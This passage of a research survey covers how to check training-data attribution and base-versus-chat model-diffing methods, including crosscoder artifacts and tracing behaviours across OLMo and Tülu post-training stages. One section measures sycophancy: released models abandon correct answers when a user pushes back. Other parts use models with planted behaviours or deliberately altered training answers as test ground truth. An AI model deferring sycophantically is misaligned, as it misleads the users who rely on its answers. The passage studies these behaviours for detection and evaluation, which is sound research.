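| Llama 3.2 1B | 85.8% | 16.5% | 35.7% | 30.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 86.6% | 3.6% | 39.3% | 29.3% |

LESS found far fewer of the sentences but chose examples whose removal did more damage, in all three models. The size of the gap is uncertain because Jiao and colleagues give no results for removing ten random examples, and they describe repeating the answering but not the retraining.

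They also designed a task in which shared words help less. For 20 entities, they changed half of the training examples to a wrong answer, such as Canada instead of Italy. A model trained on the false statement that an Italian cheese came from Canada might then also say that an Italian businessman died there. The task is to find the altered examples behind such mistakes. On Llama 3.1 8B, a method that compares the directions of gradients found 62.6% of them in its top 50, and a simpler method that compares the model's internal representations found 62.5%. BM25 found 31.3%. The first two methods differed only when the model was retrained without the top ten examples per entity. The false answers then persisted in 1.0% of cases with the gradient method and 20.2% with the simpler one.

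### Changing one property of the corpus at a time

Fact-tracing benchmarks differ in their texts, questions and tasks, so it is hard to say why BM25 does better than other methods on some and worse on others. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on invented facts and varied one property of the training set at a time. In one task, each fact was a made-up function that always returns the same value. They varied the number of documents per fact and the number of facts, and added distractors, which are documents worded like the test question but about a different function.

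If a fact has $N$ supporting documents, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top $N$. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1, and EK-FAC's from 0.70 to 0.45. Adding distractors reduced TRAK's recall to almost zero. The number of facts had less effect. BM25 did well throughout, because each function had a unique name that keyword search could match.

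Distractors also caused problems in a more practical task from Jiao and colleagues, which was to find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 harmless ones. Adding safe refusals of toxic requests lowered LESS's score on Pythia 1B from 0.704 to 0.515 (1 is perfect), while the score of WildGuard, a safety classifier that reads only the text, barely changed.

Yu and colleagues traced the failures on invented facts to how methods score a document. Only a few tokens state the fact, but the usual score averages over all of them. The standard training loss makes this worse. If the model gives a token probability $p$, then

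$$\nabla L_{\text{standard}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where $L_{\text{log-odds}} = -\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. A token that the model predicts with 99% confidence keeps only a hundredth of its log-odds gradient. The tokens that the model has learned best, which may be the ones that state the fact, therefore count least.

Using the log-odds gradient removes this factor, and averaging only the ten highest-scoring tokens removes most of the irrelevant ones. In one test with distractors, a plain gradient product had a recall of 0.01. Recall rose to 0.35 with log-odds alone, 0.30 with token selection alone, and 1.00 with both.

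The researchers then removed top-ranked documents from FTRACE and retrained with eight seeds. With the largest removals, factual accuracy fell by 40% when TRAK used log-odds gradients, compared with 8% when it didn't. Selecting tokens made much less difference in this test than on the invented facts. Retraining gives better evidence about cause than recall does, because recall counts all 50 documents about a fact as correct. Together they are the only source of the fact, but removing any one of them might change nothing.

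For behaviours other than stating facts, testers usually have no such answer key. Xia, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs*, studied what leads OLMo models to state how confident they are in an answer. For each question, they used BM25 to find texts resembling the question and answer, and others resembling the request for a confidence rating. They then compared gradients to estimate which group had more influence. In OLMo 2 13B, the texts about confidence were more often the more influential group, which suggests that the model imitates expressions of certainty. However, the question-related texts had more influence on average. BM25 selects texts by shared words, so the method would miss any influential text that shared none with either search.

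### Why retraining is a noisy answer key

Leave-one-out retraining seems to define cause exactly. Remove example $z$, train again, and measure how the loss on the query changes:

$$\tau(z, q) = L(q; \theta_{\text{without } z}) - L(q; \theta)$$

But retraining also introduces seed variation. Nguyen, Seo and Oh (2023), in *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning*, measured how much this matters for small image classifiers. They trained each version ten times and used the last five checkpoints of every run. With different starting weights, the average p-value for the effect of removing one image was 0.331 on handwritten digits and 0.692 on photographs, so for a typical pair of training and test images the effect was indistinguishable from noise. The digit models had only 150 training images, and removing one document from billions should usually have a far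 smaller effect.

Averaging leave-one-out results over random seeds reduces noise but requires many training runs. *LoRIF* (2026) describes a test on the smallest GPT-2 model that covered just 50 training examples. It took 2,550 training runs because each of the 50 seeds required one model trained on the full data and 50 models each trained without one of the examples. The runs for each seed shared their starting weights and data order, which removes some of the noise before averaging.

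A common alternative, the linear datamodeling score, removes many examples at once. Researchers retrain on random subsets of the data and check whether an attribution method predicts how the model's output varies from subset to subset. The score is the correlation between predictions and results. Noise lowers it even for a perfect method, as Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026) explain in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*:

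$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1 + \lambda/R}}$$

Here $R$ is the number of training runs per subset, and $\lambda$ is the variance from retraining divided by the variance from changing the subset. The table uses their median values of $\lambda$ to calculate the highest correlation that a perfect method could be expected to achieve on a typical query.

| Model and data | $\lambda$ | Highest correlation with one run | Highest correlation with five runs |
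|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9 on photographs | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| BERT on question answering | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 |
| GPT-2 on Wikipedia text | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 |

A score of 0.45 could therefore be nearly perfect for the image model and mediocre for GPT-2. Vary and colleagues estimate $\lambda$ from as few as two runs per subset and correct for it, which reproduces the usual five-run score with two to five times fewer retrainings. Single examples remain hard to test even with the correction. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* reports that the score falls sharply when each subset leaves out only one example.

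Another option is to repeat the same run and leave the example out of just one update. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) used this as ground truth in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?* to test methods that follow training step by step. Such methods usually assume plain gradient descent, but most language models are trained with AdamW, which adjusts the step size for each weight and carries momentum from earlier steps. At the lowest learning rates tested, accounting for AdamW raised the correlation with the true effects from 0.480 to 0.842 for GPT-2 and from 0.330 to 0.665 for Llama 3.2 1B. At the highest rate tested for Llama, the corrected method's correlation was only 0.276. Repeating the run removes nearly all the noise, but it measures the example's effect only in that run, and the effect could differ with another seed or data order.

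## What chat training changed inside a model

A tester can compare a base model with its chat version without the training data that attribution methods need. The comparison requires only the two sets of weights, which developers publish for almost every open model family. Most developers don't publish the chat data, so the tester knows that chat training caused the differences but has no list of what it changed. Work on Google's Gemma 2 2B and its chat version shows how a method can produce tidy but badly wrong results in this situation.

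### How a crosscoder works

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, an extension of the sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of features, which are directions in a model's activations that ideally each represent one concept. It rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few features. A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for two models.

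Both models read the same text, and the crosscoder takes the activations $h^{\text{base}}$ and $h^{\text{chat}}$ from the same layer. An encoder combines them into one number for each feature $j$, which measures how active the feature is:

$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right)$$

Training sets the vectors $e_j$ and the constant $b_j$, and ReLU replaces negative values with zero. The models share the numbers $f_j$, but each has its own decoder to turn them back into activations:

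$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + c^{\text{base}} \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + c^{\text{chat}}$$

If feature 7 stands for refusal, $d_7^{\text{base}}$ and $d_7^{\text{chat}}$ are the vectors that represent refusal in the two models. They can differ in length and direction. Training minimises this loss:

$$L = \|h^{\text{base}} - \hat{h}^{\text{base}}\|^2 + \|h^{\text{chat}} - \hat{h}^{\text{chat}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_j f_j \left(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$$

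The squared terms penalise errors in reconstructing the activations. The last term, an L1 sparsity penalty with weight $\lambda$, keeps most features inactive. It adds the lengths of a feature's two decoder vectors, which favours dropping a vector that does little to reconstruct its model's activations. For example, if a feature's chat vector has length 1, adding a base vector of length 0.1 raises the penalised length to 1.1. If the penalty used the length of the two vectors concatenated, it would rise only to 1.005.

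The lengths, or norms, of the decoder vectors then show which model a feature belongs to:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max\left(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|\right)}\right)$$

A feature with no base vector scores 1, one with no chat vector scores 0, and one with equal vectors scores 0.5. In *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) called a feature chat-only if it scored at least 0.9, base-only if it scored at most 0.1, and shared if it scored between 0.4 and 0.6. They trained a crosscoder with 73,728 features on the middle layer of the two Gemma models, using web text and chats. Of these features, 3,176 were chat-only, 1,437 were base-only and 53,569 were shared. The scores formed three separate peaks, as if chat training had added a distinct set of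 new concepts.

### How shared concepts came to look chat-only

Relatively few of the chat-only features were interpretable, so Minder and colleagues examined the loss. They found two ways a concept that exists in both models can end up as a chat-only feature.

Complete shrinkage can make a concept that both models have look exclusive to the chat model. Suppose a concept has a strength of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model, its feature has an activation of 1, and $\lambda$ is 0.5. Representing the concept fully in the base model adds $0.5 \times 0.2 = 0.10$ to the loss through the penalty. Leaving it out adds only $0.2^2 = 0.04$ through the reconstruction error, so training shrinks the base vector to zero. Leaving the concept out of the chat model would add 1, more than the 0.5 penalty for representing it fully, so the chat vector survives. The feature then scores 1, the most chat-only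 score possible, although the base model has the concept at a fifth of the strength.

The other is latent decoupling ("latent" is another word for a feature). Suppose a concept is equally strong in both models. The crosscoder could represent it with one shared feature whose two vectors each have length 1. With an activation of 3, the penalty (leaving out $\lambda$) is $3 \times (1 + 1) = 6$. The crosscoder could instead use a base-only feature and a chat-only feature that always fire together, each with one vector of length 1. The reconstruction is identical and the penalty is still $3 \times 1 + 3 \times 1 = 6$, so the loss does not favor the shared feature.

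Minder and colleagues found 109 pairs in which a chat-only feature and a base-only feature had vectors pointing in almost the same direction. In 60% of the pairs, the two features fired mainly on different text. Chat training may well have changed when the model uses those concepts, but it would be wrong to report that only the chat model has them.

### Latent Scaling and BatchTopK

To detect these errors, Minder and colleagues developed Latent Scaling, which checks for a supposedly chat-only feature directly in each model's activations. For each model $m$, it finds the multiple of the feature's chat vector that best fits the activations, and then compares the two multiples:

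$$\beta_j^{m} = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \left\| \beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - h^{m}(x_i) \right\|^2 \qquad \nu_j = \frac{\beta_j^{\text{base}}}{\beta_j^{\text{chat}}}$$

In the simplest case, a feature is either on or off and its chat vector has length 1. Then $\beta$ is the concept's strength times how often the concept is present when the feature fires. Suppose the feature fires on 100 passages. If the chat model has the concept at strength 2 in all of them, $\beta^{\text{chat}}$ is 2. If the base model has it at strength 2 in only 60 of them, $\beta^{\text{base}}$ is 1.2 and the ratio $\nu$ is 0.6. The ratio should be near 0 for a truly chat-specific feature and near 1 for a shared one.

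Applying the same calculation separately to the base model's reconstruction and its reconstruction error shows which problem occurred. The concept is in the error after complete shrinkage, because no base vector represents it, and in the reconstruction after latent decoupling, because another feature has supplied it.

They replace the L1 penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only the most active features across a batch of inputs, here an average of 100 per input. BatchTopK doesn't penalize vector length, so it doesn't push useful base vectors toward zero. It also discourages decoupling, because a base-only and chat-only pair takes up two of the limited places where one shared feature would take up one.

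The table shows how many features each kind of crosscoder assigned to the fine-tuned model alone, and what percentage of those features had a ratio above 0.6. Minder and colleagues count features above that threshold as false. The last two rows compare a chat model with a medical fine-tune, and a reasoning model with a version given further reinforcement learning.

| Models compared | L1 features | False | BatchTopK features | False |
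|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, base and chat | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base and chat | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B, base and chat | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B chat, medical fine-tune | 246 | 95.5% | 0 | none to check |
| Qwen 1.5B reasoning, further training | 59 | 98.3% | 0 | none to check |

BatchTopK produced far fewer false positives, but in the last two comparisons it flagged nothing at this threshold. The medical and reasoning training presumably changed something, so a low error rate here is not evidence that the crosscoder found the changes. The error rates also depend on Latent Scaling being right. The researchers designed that check and chose its cutoff, and they had no known ground truth to compare it with.

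### Features of the Gemma chat model

The 134 chat-only features from the BatchTopK crosscoder on Gemma were much easier to interpret. One fires when the user says something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user says it is in Paris. Another fires strongly on "When were you scared?" and much less on "When are people scared?". Others respond to jokes, requests for a summary, requests for a longer answer, or questions the model lacks the information to answer.

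Several features relate to refusal but have different triggers. A request for bomb-making instructions activates one of them, while an insult to French people activates another but not the first. Minder and colleagues added each feature's vector to the chat model's activations while the model processed a question about making cheese. With the harmful-instructions feature, the model wrote that it couldn't provide instructions for making cheese at home. With the stereotype feature, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Both responses still went on to discuss cheese.

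About 40% of the chat-only features fire mainly on the markers that separate the user's messages from the model's. Chat training uses these markers in every conversation, so it should produce some features that respond to them.

Steering shows that a feature can affect behaviour, but not how much of the difference between the models it explains. To measure that, Minder and colleagues added a set $S$ of features to the base model's activations:

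$$h_S = h^{\text{base}} + \sum_{j \in S} f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}}$$

The researchers replaced the chat model's activations with the modified base activations and let the remaining layers finish the computation. They then measured how far the resulting predictions were from the normal chat model's, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical. The better a set of features captures what chat training changed, the more it should reduce the divergence that unmodified base activations produce.

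A test on 512 chats compared the 3,176 chat-only features of the L1 crosscoder with the 3,176 highest-scoring features of the BatchTopK one. For BatchTopK, the half with the higher decoder-norm scores closed 50% of the gap near the start of the answers, and the other half closed only 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the higher-scoring half did no better than the lower-scoring half, and sometimes did worse. Ranking the same L1 features by Latent Scaling did identify the important ones. This is good evidence for Latent Scaling, because the test uses the model's predictions, which were not used to calculate the ratios.

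In the same experiment, the crosscoders missed much of the behavioural difference. Using all their features closed 78% of the gap near the start of the answers but only 59% over full answers. Over full answers, the part of the activations that the crosscoders failed to reconstruct closed slightly more of the gap than the part they reconstructed.

Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) report in a later post, *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, that a simpler method did better. They trained an ordinary sparse autoencoder on the difference between the two models' activations, and its reconstruction closed 88% of the gap, compared with about 60% for the crosscoder. They conclude that it is unclear whether crosscoders should be the default tool, and that it is hard to compare methods objectively when nobody knows the right answer.

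Without a list of true changes, researchers couldn't score the original 3,176 features to discover that most were wrong. Minder and colleagues instead noticed that many features made little sense, then found the problem by analysing the loss function. Publishing Gemma's chat data would have helped only partly, because it would show whether chat training included refusals but not whether the base model already had a concept of refusal in its middle layer.

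### Synthetic activations with known features

Researchers can get ground truth for a crosscoder by generating artificial activations instead of taking them from language models. They choose a set of concept vectors, decide which are shared and which belong to one model, and add up random combinations of them. They can then check every feature the crosscoder learns against the vectors they chose.

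*Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, by Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, used synthetic tests to explain why features exclusive to one model fired about ten times as often as shared ones in Anthropic's model comparisons. Many of these exclusive features also responded to passages that seemed unrelated to each other. In a synthetic test with 450 true concepts and room for 4,096 features, exclusive and shared features fired about equally often. With 700 concepts and room for only 1,024 features, the exclusive features fired more often, as they had in the real models.

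The researchers' explanation is that features compete for space in the dictionary. A shared feature incurs twice the penalty but reduces the error in two models, so its net benefit is twice that of a comparable exclusive feature. An exclusive feature therefore has to cover more material to be included in a crowded dictionary. Real models contain far more concepts than any dictionary can hold, so comparisons between them should have the same problem.

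To reduce the competition, the researchers reserved about 10,000 of 250,000 features for shared concepts and lowered the sparsity penalty on them. The remaining exclusive features became easier to interpret. But comparisons of real models also produced nearly equal numbers of exclusive features for both models. The basic synthetic test didn't reproduce this, while a version where concepts fired at partly different times in the two models did. This suggests some apparently exclusive features are shared concepts that the models use in slightly different contexts.

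Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a Dedicated Feature Crosscoder, whose dictionary is divided in advance into features that can represent only model A, only model B, or both. They tested it on synthetic activations with 2,048 concepts, of which 102 belonged to just one model. It found more of those 102 than a standard crosscoder did, especially when the dictionary was too small for all the concepts. It also generally produced more false positives. Some were shared concepts in the wrong part of the dictionary, and others matched no concept. Jiralerspong and Bricken consider this a worthwhile trade-off for safety work, where missing a dangerous difference is worse than investigating a false alarm.

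Their main tests on real models compared different model families. They had no list of known differences between Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Alibaba's Qwen3 8B, so they tested whether a feature's effect could carry over from one model to the other. They trained a linear map from one model's activations to the other's, used it to translate the feature's vector, and steered both models. A language model judged how similar the results were. By this test, a Qwen feature that made answers more favourable to the Chinese Communist Party had no close equivalent in Llama. The Qwen feature appeared in all three runs with different random seeds, while a Llama feature for American exceptionalism appeared in two of the three. Most of the features in the exclusive parts did not correspond to meaningful differences in behaviour.

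The result does not carry over directly to chat training. In preliminary comparisons of base models with fine-tuned versions, Jiralerspong and Bricken encountered "mirror features", as earlier researchers had, and they say the method can struggle with such comparisons. Synthetic activations also have a more general weakness as ground truth. The researchers build them by adding up concept vectors, which is the structure that crosscoders assume. If real models represent some changes in another way, a crosscoder could pass the synthetic test and still miss those changes.

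Planted models avoid that problem because their activations are real. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, used ten of them to test a crosscoder with an extra loss term for the difference between the models:

$$L_{\Delta} = \left\| \left(h^{\text{ft}} - h^{\text{base}}\right) - \left(W^{\text{ft}} - W^{\text{base}}\right) z \right\|^2$$

Here $z$ contains the activations of the features not reserved for shared concepts, and the matrices $W$ contain their decoder vectors. A crosscoder trained with the usual loss can miss a rare, small change because it contributes little to the total error, but this term penalises missing it. The new crosscoder found features that controlled the planted behaviours in all the settings tested, while earlier crosscoders found none with comparable effects. It performed about as well as the simpler Activation Difference Lens. As with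 the lens, success on models with narrow planted behaviours may not carry over to chat training.

### Comparing models that do not differ

A tester can also run a null test, a comparison where the right answer is "no difference". This measures false positives even when nobody knows what training changed. The simplest version compares a model with itself, so any feature reported as exclusive to one copy is an error.

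A null test could have exposed latent decoupling in the L1 crosscoder, since the loss allows a concept to split into two features even when the models are identical. It would have missed complete shrinkage, which happens only when a concept is stronger in one model than in the other. A Dedicated Feature Crosscoder reserves a fixed number of places for exclusive features in advance, even if the models are the same, so the tester has to check whether anything meaningful fills them.

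Null tests appear to be rare in model diffing, but *Measured or Real?* (2026) reports one for benchmark scores. For each test question, the researchers randomly shuffled the scores among the models, which kept the real questions and scores but removed any true difference between the models. They did this 200 times for each of four benchmarks. Their procedure still declared at least one difference in 5.0% to 7.0% of the shuffles, consistent with the 5% it was designed to allow.

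The same idea would work for methods that compare models' answers. A tester could randomly swap the two models' labels for each prompt before running the method. If the method still returned ten confident findings, the ten it usually returns would be weak evidence of a real difference between the models. Comparing two DataDecide models trained with different seeds but otherwise identically is a more demanding check, because changing the seed does produce a different model.

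### Predicting answers to unseen prompts

The remaining option is to treat each finding as a prediction and test it on new prompts. Kempf and colleagues did this to compare a method based on a sparse autoencoder with a plain language-model pipeline. They gave both methods two models' answers to the same 1,000 prompts from real users.

In the plain pipeline, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers. The pipeline groups similar differences, and a language model summarises each group as a single finding, attributed to the model that showed the behaviour in most of the group's examples. In the other method, a separate language model processes all the answers, and a sparse autoencoder records which features are active inside that model. A language model then describes the features that differ most in frequency between the two sets of answers, and these descriptions become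 the findings.

Kempf and colleagues scored each finding's frequency and accuracy separately on 500 new prompts, because the single score used in earlier work can hide the difference between them. Suppose one finding applies to 10% of prompts and always identifies the right model, while another applies to every prompt but identifies the right model only 55% of the time. Subtracting the percentage of prompts with wrong answers from the percentage with right ones gives 10 points for both, although the second finding is barely better than guessing.

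The plain pipeline and the autoencoder method performed about equally well on accuracy and frequency, but the plain pipeline's findings were usually more useful as descriptions. For example, it found that a newer Gemini version "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the autoencoder method reported more pipe and hyphen characters. Only the plain pipeline detected that a model trained on risky financial advice gave shorter answers, averaging 68 tokens instead of 496. The autoencoder method was better at finding some details, such as the newer Gemini version's greater use of mathematical notation.

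The result is a useful baseline, since a more complicated method should find something that reading the answers does not. But it doesn't show that a plain pipeline can replace a crosscoder. The autoencoder in this study processed the text of the answers, not the activations of the models being compared, and none of the three comparisons paired a base model with its chat version. That comparison may be a poor fit for this approach, because many of the differences it found would only reflect that one model has learned to act as an assistant and the other has not.

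Kempf and colleagues checked why both methods had missed the planted assumption that the user is a woman, and found that the model never stated it on these prompts. They suggest that access to the model's activations might have revealed it. A crosscoder that found such an assumption would get no credit on a test of this kind, because the assumption would not help predict any of the 500 answers.

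## Following a behaviour through the stages of an open post-training recipe

A base model goes through several stages of training to become a chat model, and comparing only the base and chat models doesn't separate the effects of each stage. A few developers publish a checkpoint after every stage, along with the data for that stage. A tester can then measure a behaviour at each checkpoint and see when it changed.

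### What the open recipes contain

Most of this work uses three releases from the Allen Institute for AI. Tülu 3 is a post-training recipe that starts from Meta's Llama 3.1 base models, while OLMo 2 and OLMo 3 start from the institute's own. Each release includes the SFT, DPO and RLVR data and a checkpoint after each stage. OLMo 2 takes its SFT mixture from Tülu 3. Laubrock (2026) reports in *Represented but misread* that this mixture contains 939,344 conversations.

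OLMo 3's Think, Instruct and RL-Zero branches all start from one base model. Instruct splits off from Think after the first SFT stage, then has its own SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning stages. RL-Zero has separate 7-billion-parameter versions for maths, code, precise instructions, general chat and a mix of them. Ettinger and colleagues removed RL-Zero prompts that overlapped with the earlier training data, because such contamination can mislead RLVR research.

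The OLMo 3 post-training datasets share the name Dolci. The table shows the kinds of prompts in the Instruct datasets. Precise instructions are prompts with constraints that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Kind of prompt | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat and precise instructions | 21% | 28% | 51% |
| Maths | 13% | 10% | 37% |
| Coding | 15% | 16% | 12% |
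| Safety | 5% | 10% | 0% |
| Logic, other checkable reasoning and tool use | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| Everything else | 14% | 35% | 0% |
| Total prompts | 2,152,112 | 259,922 | 171,950 |

The Think datasets are similar in size, with 2,268,468 SFT examples for the 7-billion-parameter model, 200,000 preference pairs and 104,869 reinforcement learning prompts. Maths and science make up 42% of the SFT examples and code another 30%.

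These categories describe the prompts. The responses matter at least as much, and other models wrote most of them. In many of the preference pairs, the chosen response comes from Qwen3 32B and the rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which is about a fiftieth of the size. A model trained on such pairs can learn from any difference between the two Qwen models, including style and willingness to refuse, whatever the prompts are about.

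The final Think SFT checkpoint is a weighted average of two checkpoints trained with different learning rates, so no single training run produced those weights.

### Sycophancy at 13 checkpoints

Different studies had traced sycophancy, the tendency to give way to a user's wrong opinion, to pretraining, SFT or preference training. Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, measured it at 13 checkpoints from five model lineages. They had separate SFT and DPO checkpoints for OLMo 2 and Tülu 3, but could compare only the base and released models for Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5 and Mistral.

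They gave each model multiple-choice questions with and without a sentence such as "I think the answer is B". Counting changed answers would have been misleading, because a model that is surer of its answer changes it less often even if the suggestion affects it just as much. The researchers therefore separated the two quantities:

$$\text{gap} = \log p(\text{own answer}) - \log p(\text{suggested answer})$$

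$$\text{push} = \text{gap}_{\text{without suggestion}} - \text{gap}_{\text{with suggestion}}$$

Suppose a base model gives its own answer a probability of 50% and the suggested one 20%, while its chat version gives them 90% and 1%. The gaps in log probability are 0.9 and 4.5. If the suggestion shifts each gap by 2 in favour of the suggested answer, the base model changes its answer and the chat model doesn't. These numbers are invented, but post-training did multiply the typical lead of a model's preferred answer over its runner-up by about two to twenty.

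Every base model already deferred to a claim in the prompt, as measured by push. But when the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their answers, including nearly all of those they held most firmly. The released models gave up more than half of their loosely held correct answers and between 6% and 52% of the fifth they held most firmly.

In the Tülu 3 lineage this change came at SFT. The SFT checkpoint gave way to the user's challenge more than any other, and DPO then reduced the tendency. In OLMo 2 the tendency grew at every stage from SFT to the final model. The researchers excluded the OLMo 2 base model because it stopped answering with a letter after the challenge, so they could measure the behaviour only from SFT onward, and it may have begun earlier.

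The finding that DPO makes the model give in less therefore holds for Tülu 3 but not for OLMo 2, even though OLMo 2 took its SFT mixture from Tülu 3. The two lineages have different base models and went through separate DPO stages, and Yao and colleagues say that their study cannot identify which ingredient of a recipe is responsible. They also looked only at the model's answer letter, so a model that reasons at length before replying might behave differently.

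### A judgement that SFT made worse

Laubrock used checkpoints from different training stages to test whether post-training changes what a model represents or how it turns that into an answer. Six base models and their post-trained versions judged whether German texts were written by a person or an AI. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's activations, could separate the two kinds of text well, but the models' own answers could not, and post-training made those answers worse on average.

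The measure was sensitivity, which is zero for guessing and negative when a model rates human texts as more AI-like than AI texts:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\, z(\text{AUC})$$

Here $z$ converts the AUC into standard deviations of a normal distribution. Post-training lowered $d'$ by 0.34 on average. For a model performing at chance, a drop of that size would lower the AUC from 0.50 to about 0.41.

In OLMo 2 and Apertus 1.5, another open model with stage checkpoints, the change happened during SFT. Laubrock joined the lower layers of one checkpoint to the upper layers of the other and found that the weights responsible were in the early layers, so the change was not just in how the models phrased their final answers. Yet post-training improved the same two models at a different judgement, whether a negated statement such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China" is true. A tester asking whether SFT had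 improved the models' judgement would therefore need to specify which kind of judgement.

### Changes during preference training and reinforcement learning

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested how OLMo 3 Think weighs conflicting sources. The model read a workplace chat in which four sources gave different estimates of a number, and then gave its own. They scored its reliance on one of the sources, an analyst, as follows:

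$$\text{SPI} = \frac{\text{model's answer} - \text{others' average}}{\text{analyst's figure} - \text{others' average}}$$

The average includes only the other sources that took a side. If the analyst says 50%, the others average 80% and the model answers 56%, the score is 0.8.

In some versions the analyst described a sound method, and in others the analyst described an unsuitable one in technical jargon. The difference in score measures how sensitive the model is to unsound methods. A second comparison kept the sound method and replaced valid statistics with impossible ones.

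| Checkpoint | Sensitivity to unsound methods | Sensitivity to impossible statistics |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 0.44 | 0.02 |
| DPO | 0.39 | 0.02 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3 | 0.53 | 0.05 |
| Reinforcement learning, OLMo 3.1 | 0.61 | 0.06 |

Pradhan and Goley write that sensitivity to unsound methods rises monotonically, but in their figures it drops at DPO. The 95% intervals, 0.42 to 0.47 after SFT and 0.37 to 0.42 after DPO, barely touch, so the drop is probably not just test noise. Each stage has only one training run, though, so the intervals don't cover differences between runs. A tester who took the ground truth from the paper's text would mark a correct finding about DPO as an error.

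The last step in the table is an unusually clean comparison because only the amount of training differs. OLMo 3.1 Think came from continuing the same reinforcement learning run on the same data, from 750 steps to 2,300. The model's score on the safety benchmarks that Ettinger and colleagues used also rose, from 68.8 to 83.6, although they list no safety datasets among its reinforcement learning prompts. The extra training very probably caused the rise, but it is not obvious from the data which prompts were responsible.

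Branches help in a similar way, because two models can share their history up to a known point. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, used OLMo 3's to study whether a model's explanations of its answers are informative. Another model predicts how the first will answer a slightly altered question, with and without the explanation. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

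$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy}_{\text{with}} - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{accuracy}_{\text{without}}}$$

Raising accuracy from 70% to 79%, for example, gives 0.3. Scores rose through post-training in both the Think and Instruct branches, up to 34.3% for the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 3.1 Think, except at the point where the branches divide. Training the Think SFT checkpoint further on the Instruct SFT data lowered its score. Comparing only the base model with the finished Instruct model would not have shown this drop.

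### The values of OLMo 3 Instruct

*Where Does Olmo Get Its Values?* (Sun, Conmy and Engels) follows a much broader property, which values the model favours, through the training history of the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model. It uses an existing evaluation of 43,960 queries, each of which makes the model choose implicitly between two of 265 values. Each query comes with 14 sample responses written by Claude Opus 4, seven for each value, ranging from strongly opposed to strongly in favour. A judge model compares OLMo's response with these samples and places it on both scales, and the value with the higher placing counts as the model's choice.

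The researchers turned the wins into a ranking with a Bradley–Terry model, which also underlies many rankings of chess players and chatbots. It gives each value $i$ a score $s_i$ so that

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i} + e^{s_j}}$$

A value whose score is one point higher than another's should win about 73% of their contests.

They repeated this for the base model and after Think SFT, Instruct SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning. The ranking changed most during Instruct SFT and DPO. Values related to safety, such as responsiveness to trauma and suitability for the user's age, rose during SFT and fell during DPO, while values such as luxury and sexual freedom fell and then rose. The share of safety prompts is twice as large in the preference data as in the SFT data, so counting them would not have predicted the fall in safety values.

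Reinforcement learning changed the ranking little. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because its rewards were all verifiable. But the Instruct branch's reinforcement learning data include almost 50,000 general chat prompts, and Ettinger and colleagues describe using a judge model for prompts of this kind. The explanation may still be partly right, since most prompts in the data are maths, code and precise instructions.

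Whether safety falls during DPO also depends on the measure. On the developers' safety benchmarks, the same model scored 89.5 after SFT, 89.9 after DPO and 87.6 after reinforcement learning. The 32-billion-parameter model's score did fall at DPO, from 92.1 to 88.9. The values evaluation and the benchmarks may cover different requests, but a diffing method that reported "less cautious after DPO" for the first model would agree only with the values evaluation.

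### Predicting the changes before training

Sun and colleagues then tried to predict what DPO would do to the ranking from the preference data and the SFT checkpoint alone. They ran the checkpoint on both responses in each pair and subtracted its activations on the rejected response from those on the chosen one. The average difference over the dataset gives a rough direction in which training should push the model. They also used the evaluation's sample responses to build a vector for each value. The predicted change for value $v$ is the dot product of the two:

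$$\hat{\Delta}_v = w_v \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(h(\text{chosen}_i) - h(\text{rejected}_i)\right)$$

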